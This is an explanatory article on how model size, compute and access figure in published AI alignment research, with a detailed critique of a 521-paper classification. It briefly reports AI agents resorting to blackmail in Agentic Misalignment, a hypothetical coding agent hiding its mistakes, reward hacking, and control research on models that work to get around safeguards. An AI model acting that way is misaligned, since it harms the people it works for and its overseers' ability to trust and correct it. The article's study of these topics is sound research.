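# Model scale and compute in published alignment research

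## How model size, compute, access and impact are measured

AI alignment research studies how to make AI systems pursue the goals that their developers and users intend. It is part of AI safety, the wider effort to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Some alignment research is pure theory, but most published work today reports experiments on neural networks, especially large language models, which are trained first to predict text and then to act as assistants or agents. The networks range from small models that a laptop can train in minutes to the commercial systems of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. People in the field call these companies and a few like them frontier labs, and they call the most capable general-purpose models of the day frontier models.

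Researchers disagree about whether useful safety research requires the most capable models or can be done on weaker ones. If it requires the most capable models, a company can count building them as a contribution to safety, and a pause in AI development would also delay safety research. Both arguments are much weaker if less capable models are sufficient.

### The dispute over frontier models

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives the need to do safety research on frontier systems as a major reason the company exists. It argues that the most serious problems might arise only in models near human level, that some safety methods work only on large models, and that researchers must study how methods change with scale and, if large models turn out to be dangerous, gather evidence of this from them. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar case that year in OpenAI's *Planning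 for AGI and beyond*: "Our best safety work has come from working with our most capable models."

Critics hold that researchers can still do plenty of alignment work with theory and weaker models. Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, saw Altman's sentence in draft and responded to it in *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"* (2023). He wrote that if progress in capabilities stopped at once, there would still be "many years' worth of alignment work" to catch up on, for example in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

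The two camps are closer than this suggests. Anthropic also reported progress in interpretability on small language models, and planned to deliberately train dangerous traits into models too weak to do harm. Soares granted that safety and capabilities are often connected. The remaining disagreement is largely about how much safety work needs frontier models. Published papers can help answer that, at least for work already done.

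The value of a slowdown also depends on when it happens. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), compares a slowdown in 2023 to studying human psychology through "experiments on bacteria", because the models of that time could not deceive or act coherently enough to be worth the wait. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two with them could greatly reduce the risk. Amodei now wants time for alignment work, as Soares did three years earlier, but they still disagree about whether the 2023 models were good enough to learn from. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, the pseudonymous critic CA23 (2026) doubts that Anthropic will have that time. CA23 reads the company's plan as a race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, followed by a pause for alignment research, and expects Anthropic's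 lead at that point to be less than a month.

### Parameters, FLOP and GPU-hours

Researchers usually measure a model's size by its number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. Compute is the total amount of arithmetic in a calculation, measured in FLOPs. One FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as an addition or multiplication.

Two rules of thumb connect them. When a language model reads or writes one token (a word or a piece of a word), each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition. Running a model with N parameters therefore costs about 2N FLOP per token. Training must also work out how each parameter should change, by passing the error backwards through the network, and this backward pass costs about twice as much as the forward one, or 4N. Together that makes 6N per token, so for D training tokens the total compute C is

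C = 6ND

Take a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion tokens of training text. Training costs 6 × 10⁹ × (2 × 10¹⁰) = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. Having the finished model write a million tokens costs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP, which is 60,000 times less. This is why a group that could never train a large model can often afford to experiment on one. (Both rules leave out some costs, notably one that grows with the length of the text the model has in view.)

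Converting FLOP into hours requires the hardware's speed in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). The two abbreviations are easy to confuse, but FLOP measures an amount of work and FLOP/s measures a rate. Nvidia's H100, a graphics processor (GPU) common in AI research, has a peak speed of about 990 teraflop/s, or 990 trillion operations per second, in the 16-bit arithmetic typical of training. Training runs often reach only 30 to 50% of the peak because chips spend time waiting for data. At a sustained 400 teraflop/s, the example above takes 300,000 seconds, or about 83 GPU-hours, which is 83 hours on one GPU or a little over ten on a machine with eight. The older A100, with a peak of 312 teraflop/s, would need about three times as long. If a paper gives its GPU-hours without naming the chip, an estimate of the alignment experiment's compute could therefore be off by a factor of three or more.

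Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which send each token through only part of the network. When their training compute is estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens, only the active parameters, those used for each token, should be counted. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI, lists one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models with 235 billion parameters, 22 billion of them active, and a training compute of 4.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The formula gives that figure from the 22 billion active parameters and the roughly 36 trillion training tokens that Alibaba reported. Using all 235 billion parameters would give an estimate more than ten times too high.

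Model size has also become a poorer guide to training compute. Training data per active parameter in open-weight models, those whose parameters anyone can download, has grown about 3.1-fold a year since 2022, according to a finding listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. At that rate, two models of equal size released two years apart would differ almost tenfold in training compute.

Compute also does not determine how capable a model is. Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, OpenAI's flagship model of 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Its estimate for Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, is 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a third as much. But Kimi K2.5 scores 148 on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, while the original GPT-4 scores 126. Better training methods and data more than made up for the lower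 compute.

Nobody outside the company can make this comparison for most recent closed models. The same table has no compute figure for Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and its figures for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are marked as speculative. Anyone studying the scale of safety research across hundreds of papers therefore has to work mostly from model names, and judge from the name and date how close each model was to the frontier.

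### A moving frontier

Whether a model counts as "frontier" depends on the date, because the term describes its rank at a given moment. An experiment on GPT-4 was frontier research in the spring of 2023, but by early 2026 GPT-4 was 22 index points behind a freely downloadable model. Strictly, the relevant date is that of the experiments, which can be many months before the paper appears.

In early December 2026, the strongest public model was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, and the strongest open-weight model was Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on the Progress Index of the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where Fable 5.2 scored 368 and Kimi 337. Raschka expressed the gap as time by finding the first day a public closed model had reached Kimi's score. Claude Fable 5.1 had done so 93 days earlier, so open-weight models trailed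 by about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, trailed by 177 days, or about six months.

A lag of this kind grows by a day every day until somebody releases a stronger open model. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind 29 days later. The lag at launch shows no steady trend across earlier flagship releases: 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, and 95 for Kimi K3. Averages are a little more stable. Epoch AI found a mean lag of four months for the period from January 2026, up from about three in its October 2025 estimate. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimated about 4.4 months, using data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

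The measured gap between open and closed models depends more on the choice of test than on the month of measurement. On hacking tasks, open-weight models were six to seven months behind closed models in October 2026, according to Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months*. An earlier analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, put the gap at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. One likely reason for the difference is that developers can tune a model, on purpose or by accident, to tests already on the internet. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models up to October 2025, used outside data to estimate a gap of four to eight months. The three-month figure is thus the newest general estimate, but it probably understates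 the gap for anyone who wants to study, say, sabotage by a capable hacking agent on a model they can download.

All of these lags run to the best *public* model. As Raschka notes, the labs may have reached the same scores earlier in private.

### Use, need and access

Saying "this paper relied on a frontier model" can mean that its authors used one, that the result required one, or that the authors could get access to one. Often only some of these are true of a given paper.

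Suppose a university group in December 2026 studies whether a coding agent hides its mistakes when it expects punishment for them. The group runs its main experiments on Claude Fable 5.2 through an API, sending text to Anthropic's servers and getting text back without seeing the parameters. In an appendix, the group repeats the test on an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, which also hides its mistakes, but less often. The paper *used* a frontier model, though its central result, that the behaviour exists, *needed* only the small one. The group's *access* to the frontier model allowed it to question the model but not to retrain it or look inside it. The group could retrain and look inside any open-weight model that fitted on its own machines, and it had no access to anything Anthropic had not released.

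A survey that classifies papers by the names of their models would wrongly count this one as frontier research, while a survey that classifies them by the authors' employer might make the opposite error and assume that a university had no frontier access.

It is easy to record which models a paper used, since papers generally name them. It is harder to tell whether the work needed those models, because that depends on whether a weaker model would have produced the same result. In this case the appendix answers the question, but if the experiments had used only Fable 5.2, readers could only guess. A classification of 521 safety papers tries to score this need on a scale from 1 (no model needed) to 4 (frontier model necessary). The need also changes over time, since a result that only the best closed model could produce in September may be possible with a downloadable model by Christmas.

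There are more levels of access than "open" and "closed". Amazon's Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, 55 billion of them active. By the rule above, it needs about 1.1 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, which is little compute for a modern chip. But at one byte per parameter, just holding the weights takes 1.1 terabytes of memory, or fourteen GPUs with 80 gigabytes each. For a small group, "open-weight" may therefore mean models well below the best open ones. Small groups may not have to wait long for similar performance, though. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer GPU matched frontier performance within a year.

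Internal access is the fullest level, and only the developer has it. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and gave safety research priority over public release. Before the release, no outside group could have repeated a study on that model at any price. Internal access also includes versions of a model saved during training, which researchers need in order to find out when a behaviour first appeared.

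A count of papers by model size, compute, access or impact leaves out studies that were never run because nobody outside the lab that built the model had access to it. If most published results turn out to have needed only weak models, that may be because weak models are enough, or because most researchers had little else and chose questions those models could answer.

### Citations as a measure of impact

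A paper's citation count, the number of later papers that refer to it, is a readily available measure for testing whether work on larger models has more impact. Citations measure attention among people who write papers. A benchmark that many groups run or a method that others extend will collect many citations, but so will a claim that many papers try to refute.

Older papers have had longer to collect citations, so comparisons usually divide the count by the paper's age, which gives citations per paper-year. A three-year-old paper with 120 citations has a rate of 40, and a six-month-old paper with 30 has a rate of 60. The rate can mislead for new papers because it doesn't distinguish a burst of early interest from lasting influence. A few papers also receive a large share of all citations, and one of them can raise a whole group's average, so medians or the share of papers above some cutoff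 are safer measures. Citations are harder to count in alignment research because much of it appears as forum posts and company reports, which scholarly indexes cover badly.

The larger gap is that citations miss uses that never lead to a paper. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that part of Anthropic's case for its own existence is that safety techniques "once published, could be adopted by other companies". A company that builds such a technique into its training changes how its model behaves for every user, but it may never publish anything that cites the source. A safety result kept inside the company has no citations, however much it changed the product.

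This probably makes citations understate what frontier labs contribute, since those labs train the models. Fame has the opposite effect, because a paper from a company whose products are in the news attracts readers that an equally good paper from a small university group does not. Some of those readers would have read the company's paper whatever model it used.

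## A classification of 521 safety papers by their need for frontier models

Few people have tested the dispute over frontier models against published research. The most direct attempt is a classification of 521 safety papers and research posts from 2019 to 2025, posted on an online forum in 2026. An AI model read each item and scored how much its central result depended on frontier models. It was able to score 477 items, and judged that a weaker model would not have been enough for 13 of those (2.7%).

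The score is a judgement about each paper's need for frontier models. The author did not measure parameters, FLOP or GPU-hours, so model sizes and compute budgets can't be inferred from these figures.

### Where the papers came from

The author took the papers from the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions of the Shallow Review, an annual list of research programmes in technical AI safety with links to their output. Five people compiled the 2024 edition and nine compiled the 2025 edition. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* (2024) covers work that "intends to prevent very competent cognitive systems from having large unintended effects". The 2025 edition has a similar scope and leaves out most research on misuse and policy.

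Nothing suggests that the compilers chose papers by model size, so the list is a fair source for this question, though it is still a selection. They spent about an hour on each entry in 2024 and about two in 2025. For the 2024 edition, they searched conferences and preprints for work that never reaches the field's own forums, but warned that academic research was hard to find and that their list was incomplete. For 2025 they searched much more widely, including every alignment paper on the main preprint server, but still thought they had mostly found work on problems already clear enough to write a paper about. If university papers are missing, the dataset probably overstates the need for frontier models, because papers from outside the frontier labs score lower in it.

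It is less clear how the author selected items from the Shallow Reviews. The 2025 edition alone has about 800 links, but the dataset has only 521 items from all three editions. Some links lead to critiques and other pages that are not research, which may explain part of the difference, but the author gives no rule for which items to include.

The 2025 list also had errors when it came out. Someone from AE Studio, a company that tries out overlooked alignment ideas, pointed out that a language model seemed to have invented the titles of the company's three listed outputs, and that a listed critique of the company's work did not exist. The links to the three outputs were correct, and the dataset identifies each item by its web address, so the wrong titles should have done little harm.

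The sample is heavily weighted towards recent work: 268 of the 477 scored items date from 2025. The author found citation counts, as of 18 August 2026, for 409 of the 521 papers and left the others blank instead of counting them as zero.

### What the four scores mean

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol classified the papers based on each paper's text, its publication date, the models used and a note on the most capable model of the time.

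A score of 1 means that the result did not depend on experiments with AI models. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) is one example. Reward hacking occurs when a system earns a high reward while failing at the task its designers intended, and the paper's contribution is a formal definition with proofs.

Papers score 2 when non-frontier models were sufficient. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) presents a way to make networks more robust by disturbing their internal states during training. The experiments used an image classifier (ResNet-50), a text classifier (DeBERTa-v3-large) and a small chat model (Llama-2-7B-chat), none of them near the frontier in 2024.

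A score of 3 means that more capable models strengthened the work, but the central finding also appeared in weaker ones. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), AI agents in a fictional company scenario resorted to blackmail. The experiments included some of the best models of the day, such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. But the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1 also used blackmail in 79% of trials of the main scenario, so the researchers could have found the behaviour without the frontier models.

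A score of 4 means the central result needed a frontier model. *Deliberative Alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught its reasoning model o1 to think through written safety rules before answering. More computing time for reasoning led to safer answers, and the paper did not establish the result with any weaker model.

Many more than 13 of the papers used a frontier model, but the rubric reserves a 4 for those that also contain evidence that the model was necessary rather than just helpful. The *Deliberative Alignment* example suggests that the classifier was more lenient in practice. It gave the paper a 4 because the experiments relied on o1 and no weaker model had shown the effect, which doesn't establish that a weaker model would have failed. The paper would presumably have scored 3 if OpenAI had added an appendix with the same result on an older model.

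"Non-frontier" is also a broad category. DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters and needs nine 80-gigabyte GPUs, came out about five months before *Agentic Misalignment*. The model's 79% result shows that a large model some months behind the frontier was enough. At the other extreme, ResNet-50 has about 25 million parameters, and Llama-2-7B-chat, which the same paper also uses, has more than 250 times as many. A score of 2 can therefore describe an experiment that runs on a laptop or one that needs a server.

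### How often a result needed a frontier model

Of the 477 scored papers, 59 (12.4%) scored 1, 248 (52.0%) scored 2, 157 (32.9%) scored 3 and 13 (2.7%) scored 4. The median is 2 and the mean 2.26. Nearly two-thirds of the results came from theory or non-frontier models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that safety research in general requires frontier models. But stronger models did help in about a third of the papers, which is evidence against the opposite claim, that capabilities contribute little to safety research. The author rejects the strong forms of both claims.

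Thirteen papers are not many, and the 2.7% is less exact than it looks. Suppose the 477 papers were a random draw from a larger body of similar work. Wilson's formula, which copes well with shares close to zero, gives a confidence interval for the true share:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed share, n is the number of papers, and z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 13/477, the interval runs from 1.6% to 4.6%, so even the upper bound is small. The formula accounts only for sampling error, but mistakes in the scores could matter more.

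### How reliable the scores are

To test how much the wording of the instructions mattered, the author had the classifier score the same random sample of 100 papers three times. One run used the default instructions, one used instructions that pushed the classifier toward finding dependence on capable models, and one used instructions that pushed it the other way.

| Instructions | Scores 1–2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Unscored | Mean |
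|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 59 | 32 | 0 | 9 | 2.21 |
| Readier to see dependence | 53 | 40 | 5 | 2 | 2.38 |
| More reluctant | 65 | 30 | 0 | 5 | 2.18 |

The median was 2 each time, and the author concludes that results rarely depend on frontier models and that this finding is robust. That seems right, but the exact figure of 2.7% is not robust, because a change from none to five papers in a hundred is large by comparison. If the instructions that gave 4s more readily added papers at the same rate across the whole dataset, about 24 more would score 4 and the share would be close to 8%, which would still mean that more than nine in ten results did not need a frontier model.

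(One detail in the write-up does not fit the table. The author says that stricter instructions make the classifier answer "unclear" more often, but the default left nine papers unscored and the most reluctant version only five.)

The author also scored ten papers by hand and matched the classifier on five. All five disagreements were between 2 and 3, and the classifier gave the 3 in four of them. According to the author, the classifier gave a 3 whenever a larger model measurably improved the work, for example when a larger model used as a judge agreed better with human judges. The author's rule was to give a 2 if results from a non-frontier model had already established the central claim.

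If the author's rule were applied consistently, almost no result would qualify as a 3, because the rubric defines a 3 as a result that weaker models also established. The ten papers averaged 2.00 when scored by hand and 2.30 when scored by the classifier. If the same difference held across the whole set, three papers in ten would move from 3 to 2, and the share at 3 would fall from 32.9% to about 3%. Ten papers are far too few to justify that correction, but they are enough to make the boundary between 2 and 3 doubtful. As the author says, the classifier more likely overstates the share at 3 than understates it.

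The hand check provides almost no evidence about the accuracy of score 4. Only 2.7% of papers received that score, so a random sample of ten will usually contain none, and it would take a sample of about 108 to have a 95% chance of including one. Checking all 13 papers scored 4 by hand, along with a few dozen scored 3, would have been a better test.

### Highly cited papers and frontier labs

A simple count gives a minor paper as much weight as a major one. If the typical paper did not need frontier models but the important ones did, the labs would still have a good case. The author therefore looked separately at the top quarter of papers by citations per paper-year, those with at least 45.8. *Deliberative Alignment* qualifies, with 289 citations in about 20 months, or roughly 174 per year. The paper on latent adversarial training falls below the threshold, with 88 citations in about 29 months,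 or 36 per year.

The table compares these papers with the whole dataset, and frontier lab papers with all others. A paper counts as a lab paper if at least one of its organisations is a frontier lab, so a university study with one co-author from Anthropic is included. The sizes of the two affiliation groups can be calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | Papers | Scores 1–2 | Score 3 | Score 4 | Mean | Median |
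|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All scored papers | 477 | 64.4% | 32.9% | 2.7% | 2.26 | 2 |
| Top quarter by citation rate | 96 | 44.8% | 47.9% | 7.3% | 2.60 | 3 |
| Frontier-lab papers | 148 | 47.3% | 46.6% | 6.1% | 2.53 | 3 |
| Papers from elsewhere | 280 | 70.7% | 28.2% | 1.1% | 2.19 | 2 |

Highly cited papers probably depend more on capable models, although the size of the difference is very uncertain. Only seven of them score 4 (7.3%, with a 95% interval from 3.6% to 14.3%), but they make up more than half of the 13 papers with that score. If citations were unrelated to the score, one would expect two or three of the 13 to be highly cited. Seven or more would occur by chance about once in 150 tries, or perhaps once in 50 if the comparison leaves out papers without citation data.

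The rise in the median from 2 to 3, which the author calls a full category change, is less impressive, because a median moves a whole category as soon as the share on one side passes half. In the highly cited group, 43 papers scored 1 or 2 and 53 scored 3 or 4. Moving six papers from 3 to 2 would return the median to 2, and the author and the classifier disagreed half the time on the boundary between those scores.

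Frontier labs contributed to 36.3% of the papers with known affiliations and to 52.0% of the highly cited ones. About 51 of the 169 lab papers (30%) were highly cited, compared with 47 of the 296 others (16%). The author considers this difference, together with the labs' higher scores, the best evidence in the dataset for the labs' view.

Necessity of frontier models cannot explain most of the labs' lead in citations, though. Only seven highly cited papers scored 4, so at least 44 of the labs' 51 did not. Nearly half of all scored lab papers, 47.3%, did not even need the help of a stronger model, by the classifier's own generous standard. Model access may still have helped lab papers in the weaker sense of score 3, but so may the labs' fame, money or staff, and the classification does not try to separate these. The gap in score 4 between the labs and everyone else comes down to nine papers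 against three. (The remaining paper has no known affiliation.)

### Differences between subfields

The need for capable models varies more between subfields than between any other groups in the dataset. All 43 papers in theory and agent foundations, the mathematical study of goal-directed systems, scored 1 or 2, with a mean of 1.10. In interpretability, 86.5% of 104 papers scored 1 or 2. Evaluations and benchmarks, which test what models can do and how they tend to behave, is the only subfield with a median of 3, and 62.5% of its papers scored 3.

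Most of this follows from what each subfield studies. The evaluation research in *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is meant to inform labs and regulators about which capabilities models acquire and when. Its examples include a preliminary test of OpenAI's o1-preview and a paper on evaluating frontier models for dangerous capabilities. Testing an older model would not show what the newest one can do. The interpretability research in the same list includes studies of factual knowledge in GPT-2 Small, a language model from 2019, and of whether a chess-playing network looks ahead. Interpretability researchers often want to know how a particular mechanism works, which is easier to analyze in a small network that has it.

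The compilers also say that evaluation is arguably a useful input to safety work rather than safety work itself. If evaluation papers are excluded, safety research looks less dependent on capable models than it does in the overall figures.

In control and monitoring, 8.9% of papers score 4, the largest share of any area. Control research assumes that a model may be working against its users and looks for ways to get useful work from it safely. Testing a safeguard against such a model requires one capable of getting around it, so the high share makes sense. But 8.9% is only four or five papers, with a 95% interval of roughly 4% to 20%, so it is uncertain whether control depends on frontier models more than other areas, such as evaluations, do.

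The author infers that a pause in frontier development would barely affect theory and interpretability, but could slow work on control and scalable oversight (methods for supervising systems that may be more capable than their supervisors). That is plausible for getting results, but one objection to research behind the frontier is that its results often might not hold for later models. Suppose a safety method has a 25% chance of failing with each new generation of models. After three generations without a test, the chance that it still works is 0.75³, or 42%. The 25% is only an illustration, and a proof about reward hacking remains valid when a new model comes out. But an interpretability method that works on GPT-2 may well need checking on a frontier model before it is used there, and the original paper's score does not count that later work.

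### Open and closed models

The author also compared 330 of the papers by the kind of access they used, excluding 51 others that used no model or an unknown one. The author does not account for the remaining 140.

| Models used | All 330 papers | 93 highly cited papers |
|---|---|---|
| Both open and closed | 64.2% | 72.0% |
| Open-weight only | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| Closed, through an API only | 8.2% | 11.8% |
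| Closed, internal access only | 1.8% | 3.2% |

Most papers used both open-weight and closed models, and highly cited papers did so slightly more often. The share that used only open-weight models is half as large among highly cited papers. The author concludes that influential work stands out for its access to both kinds of model, and that the share using only closed models is no larger among highly cited papers.

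The published shares do not support the second half of that conclusion. API-only papers make up 8.2% of the 330 papers and 11.8% of the highly cited ones. The author calls this essentially unchanged, but the second share is more than two-fifths larger. When papers that need internal access are included, the closed-only share is 10.0% of the 330 and 15.1% of the highly cited group. The 330 include the highly cited papers, which hides some of the difference. Among the other 237 papers the closed-only share is 8.0%, a little over half the share in the highly cited group. Only 14 highly cited papers are closed-only, so chance could account for the gap, but the table is not evidence that closed-only papers are no more common among influential work.

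The fall in open-only papers is much firmer, since it compares 12 of 93 papers with 73 of 237, but it is harder to interpret. "Both open and closed" could describe a group that ran the same experiment on eight models from five companies, or one that studied a single small open-weight model and paid for API access to have a stronger model grade the answers. The author notes that stronger models did much of the scoring, sorting and data generation in these papers. If grading is enough to put a paper in the mixed category, part of the breadth comes from this common practice rather than from studying more models.

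### The trend since 2019

The share of papers with a score of 1 or 2 fell from 88.0% in the pooled years 2019 to 2022 to 61.3% in 2023, and the share at 3 nearly tripled. From 2023 through 2025, the share at 1 or 2 stayed between 61.3% and 64.8%, and the share at 3 rose by about three points. The author suggests that the arrival of capable chat models gave researchers something new to study and work with, and that the field then stabilized.

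Judging by the published percentages, however, the early period contains only about 25 papers, 22 of them with a score of 1 or 2. All of them came from lists that first appeared in 2023, so they are papers that someone still thought worth listing then, and they may not be typical of what people published at the time.

The share of papers at score 4 fell from 6.5% in 2023 to 1.9% (five out of 268) in 2025, which the author takes as evidence against the idea that the field increasingly needs frontier models. The author does not give the count for 2023, but only four out of 62 or six out of 93 would fit the published shares and totals. So the number of frontier-dependent papers hardly changed, while the number of other papers in the sample grew three- or fourfold. A gap in shares this large would arise by chance about 4 to 7% of the time, depending on which 2023 count is right. If it was four,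 relabelling two of those papers would remove most of the gap. This is weak evidence of a decline, but there is no sign of a rise either.

The scores are relative to the frontier at the time. A 2025 paper gets a 2 if it used a model well below the best of 2025, and such a model could be better than anything that existed in 2022. The flat trend since 2023 therefore does not support the author's further conclusion that the minimum capability safety research needs has stayed the same while the frontier has advanced enormously. The share of 2s would have been just as flat if researchers had consistently used models about a year behind the frontier.

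The scores can't be used to settle the argument between Amodei and Soares about a pause, because the two disagree about absolute capability, specifically whether the models of 2023 were good enough to learn from. To know whether safety researchers could have done their 2025 work with the models of 2022, one would need to know the absolute capability of the weakest model that produced each result.

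### Research the list cannot show

The author concedes that the dataset has no unpublished work from inside frontier labs, where one would expect the most frontier-dependent research. The Shallow Reviews indicate how uneven publication is. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* estimates that more than 1,000 full-time workers, mainly in the labs' post-training teams, adjust models' behaviour after the initial training, while only 10 to 50 work on sparse coding, a technique for splitting a network's internal activity into recognisable concepts. Yet the 2025 edition lists 44 outputs for sparse coding and only 16 for alignment work in post-training, though it still estimates that more than 500 workers do alignment work of this kind overall. Much of the post-training teams' work is ordinary product work, so these numbers exaggerate the amount of unpublished safety research. They do show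 that counting papers gives a small, open group far more weight than a large, secretive one.

Unpublished work could raise the share of results that needed a frontier model. Frontier labs contributed to 148 of the scored papers. If they had left another 148 results unpublished, and all of those had needed a frontier model, the share at score 4 would be 161 of 625, or 26%. That is nearly ten times the published figure, but even under this deliberately extreme assumption, about three-quarters of the results would not have needed a frontier model.

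The scores also give little weight to the possibility that frontier models are needed to notice something first, even if weaker models can show it afterwards. If a team discovers a behaviour in the newest model and then finds it in an older one before publishing, its paper scores 3. If the team publishes only the first result, its paper scores 4. When another team finds the behaviour in an older model a year later, that paper scores 2 and makes the field look less dependent on frontier models. The first paper might also lose its 4 if someone rescored it in light of the later result.

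The author's stated aim is to measure whether researchers could have established each result with a weaker model, whichever model they used. That is a reasonable definition of necessity, but it ignores timing. Being able to find a behaviour in a 2023 model is of little help if researchers only thought to look for it after seeing it in a 2025 model.

The author predicts that if safety research needs frontier models, results should appear soon after the capability they depend on, and that if it does not, the delays should be long and irregular. These predictions could be tested with published papers, but none of the reported results tests them. A test would require knowing, for each paper, when the first model with the necessary capability appeared and when the experiments were run.

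## Larger automated readings of the safety literature

*Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?*, the classification of 521 papers, found only 13 results that needed a frontier model, too few for firm conclusions about research that depends on one. Three other surveys from 2026 each used language models to read thousands of safety papers. None of them recorded parameters or FLOP, so their larger samples help less than one would hope. One scored papers for compute, but its author has reported no results from those scores. The other two recorded subfields, methods or affiliations, which suggest what access to models the researchers needed but not how large the models were.

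### The three samples

*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* describes a database that an AI can search for relevant work, built by a former quantitative trader new to the field. Claude first found about 350 safety papers. The author then collected roughly 8,000 papers that cited at least three of those, and Claude read the 3,000 or so that it was confident were about AI safety. The database now holds close to 4,000 papers.

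Claude also scored each paper for "Compute Requirements", novelty and applicability. The compute score is the closest any of the three surveys comes to measuring scale, but the post doesn't include the wording of the question, the distribution of the scores, or a comparison of universities with companies. The author advises against relying much on the scores. One reason for caution is that the author switched partway through from Claude Opus 4.6 to the cheaper Sonnet 4.6, which read about 70% of the papers. If the two models judge compute differently, scores from before and after the switch will differ for that reason alone.

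The second survey, also a forum post, covers all 55,794 papers accepted at the main machine learning conferences (ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS) since 2019, except NeurIPS 2026, which had not yet taken place. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a low-cost model, read each title and abstract and labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as AI safety. AI safety's share of accepted papers was 0.3% in 2019, 0.7% in 2020 and 2021, 1.0% in 2022 and 1.5% in 2023. It then rose to 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

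*Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026) examines whether safety research deals with harm to Black communities. Silva and Oduro used two DeepSeek models to classify 69,290 papers from ten machine learning, language processing and AI ethics venues between 2020 and 2025, and identified 2,182 safety papers. None of these named Black communities in the abstract.

| Survey | Papers considered | Safety papers | What the model read | Closest thing to scale |
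|---|---|---|---|---|
| *I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* | About 8,000, plus 350 starting papers | Close to 4,000 | The papers | Compute score, no reported results |
| Three-conference survey | 55,794 | 2,328 | Titles and abstracts, then affiliations and acknowledgements | Subfield, affiliation |
| Silva and Oduro | 69,290 | 2,182 | Titles and abstracts | Subfield, method, evidence |

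The two conference surveys found similar shares of safety papers. Silva and Oduro put the share at 1.5% in 2023, 4.0% in 2024 and 6.4% in 2025, within 0.3 points of the other survey each year. Both surveys sorted papers into almost the same four classes and used models from the same developer, so their agreement suggests only that the method gives repeatable results. A different definition of safety could still give very different ones.

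Both also leave out workshop papers, preprints and company reports. The Claude database includes preprints, but it finds papers through citations, so it misses research published only on websites. One commenter pointed to two such sources of interpretability research, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits site and the online journal Distill. The author found that the database lacked two papers from Transformer Circuits and everything from Distill.

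### Fewer company papers

The three-conference survey also included a full-text pass over the safety papers. This pass searched each paper's front matter and acknowledgements for a fixed list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and a language model checked every match. About 600 of the roughly 2,300 retrievable papers had a confirmed link to at least one of these. The search did not cover the methods sections, where researchers usually name their models, so it does not show which models they used.

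The sample is very different from that of the 521-paper study. Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51, which makes at most 232 papers, or about 10% of the total. The compilers estimate that they missed about a tenth of affiliations, but this hardly changes the share. In the 521-paper study, frontier labs contributed to 36% of papers with known affiliations. That study may have counted more companies as frontier labs, but probably not enough to explain the gap. Much of the growth at conferences comes from researchers with no link to any organisation on the list. In 2019, five of nine safety papers had such a link, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026.

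The earlier scores give a rough idea of how much this matters. They put 6.1% of frontier-lab papers and 1.1% of other papers in the category that needed a frontier model. If those rates also held at the conferences, with labs contributing to a tenth of the papers, the overall share would be

0.10 × 6.1% + 0.90 × 1.1% ≈ 1.6%

instead of 2.7%. The share of papers for which theory or weaker models were enough would rise from 64% to about 68%. So the choice of sample does change the result, but not by much, because most lab papers did not need a frontier model either.

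The mix of subfields could matter more. Control and monitoring, the area with the largest share of frontier-dependent results, made up about a tenth of the scored papers in the 521-paper study, but only 62 of the 2,328 papers in the three-conference survey (2.7%) and 20 of the 2,182 in Silva and Oduro's (0.9%). Theory, which needs no model, is also scarcer in the three-conference survey, where 27 papers (1.2%) are on agent foundations, compared with 9% on theory and agent foundations in the 521-paper study.

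### What the methods suggest about access

Silva and Oduro also recorded what kinds of methods and evidence each paper used. A paper can use several kinds, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

| Method or evidence | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 68.5% | 93.8% |
| Model internals | 2.2% | 37.6% |
| Attacks | 3.5% | 21.4% |
| Human studies | 10.5% | 1.1% |
| Participant data | 9.8% | 1.1% |
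| Deployed systems | 4.8% | 0.8% |
| Audits | 4.9% | 0.4% |

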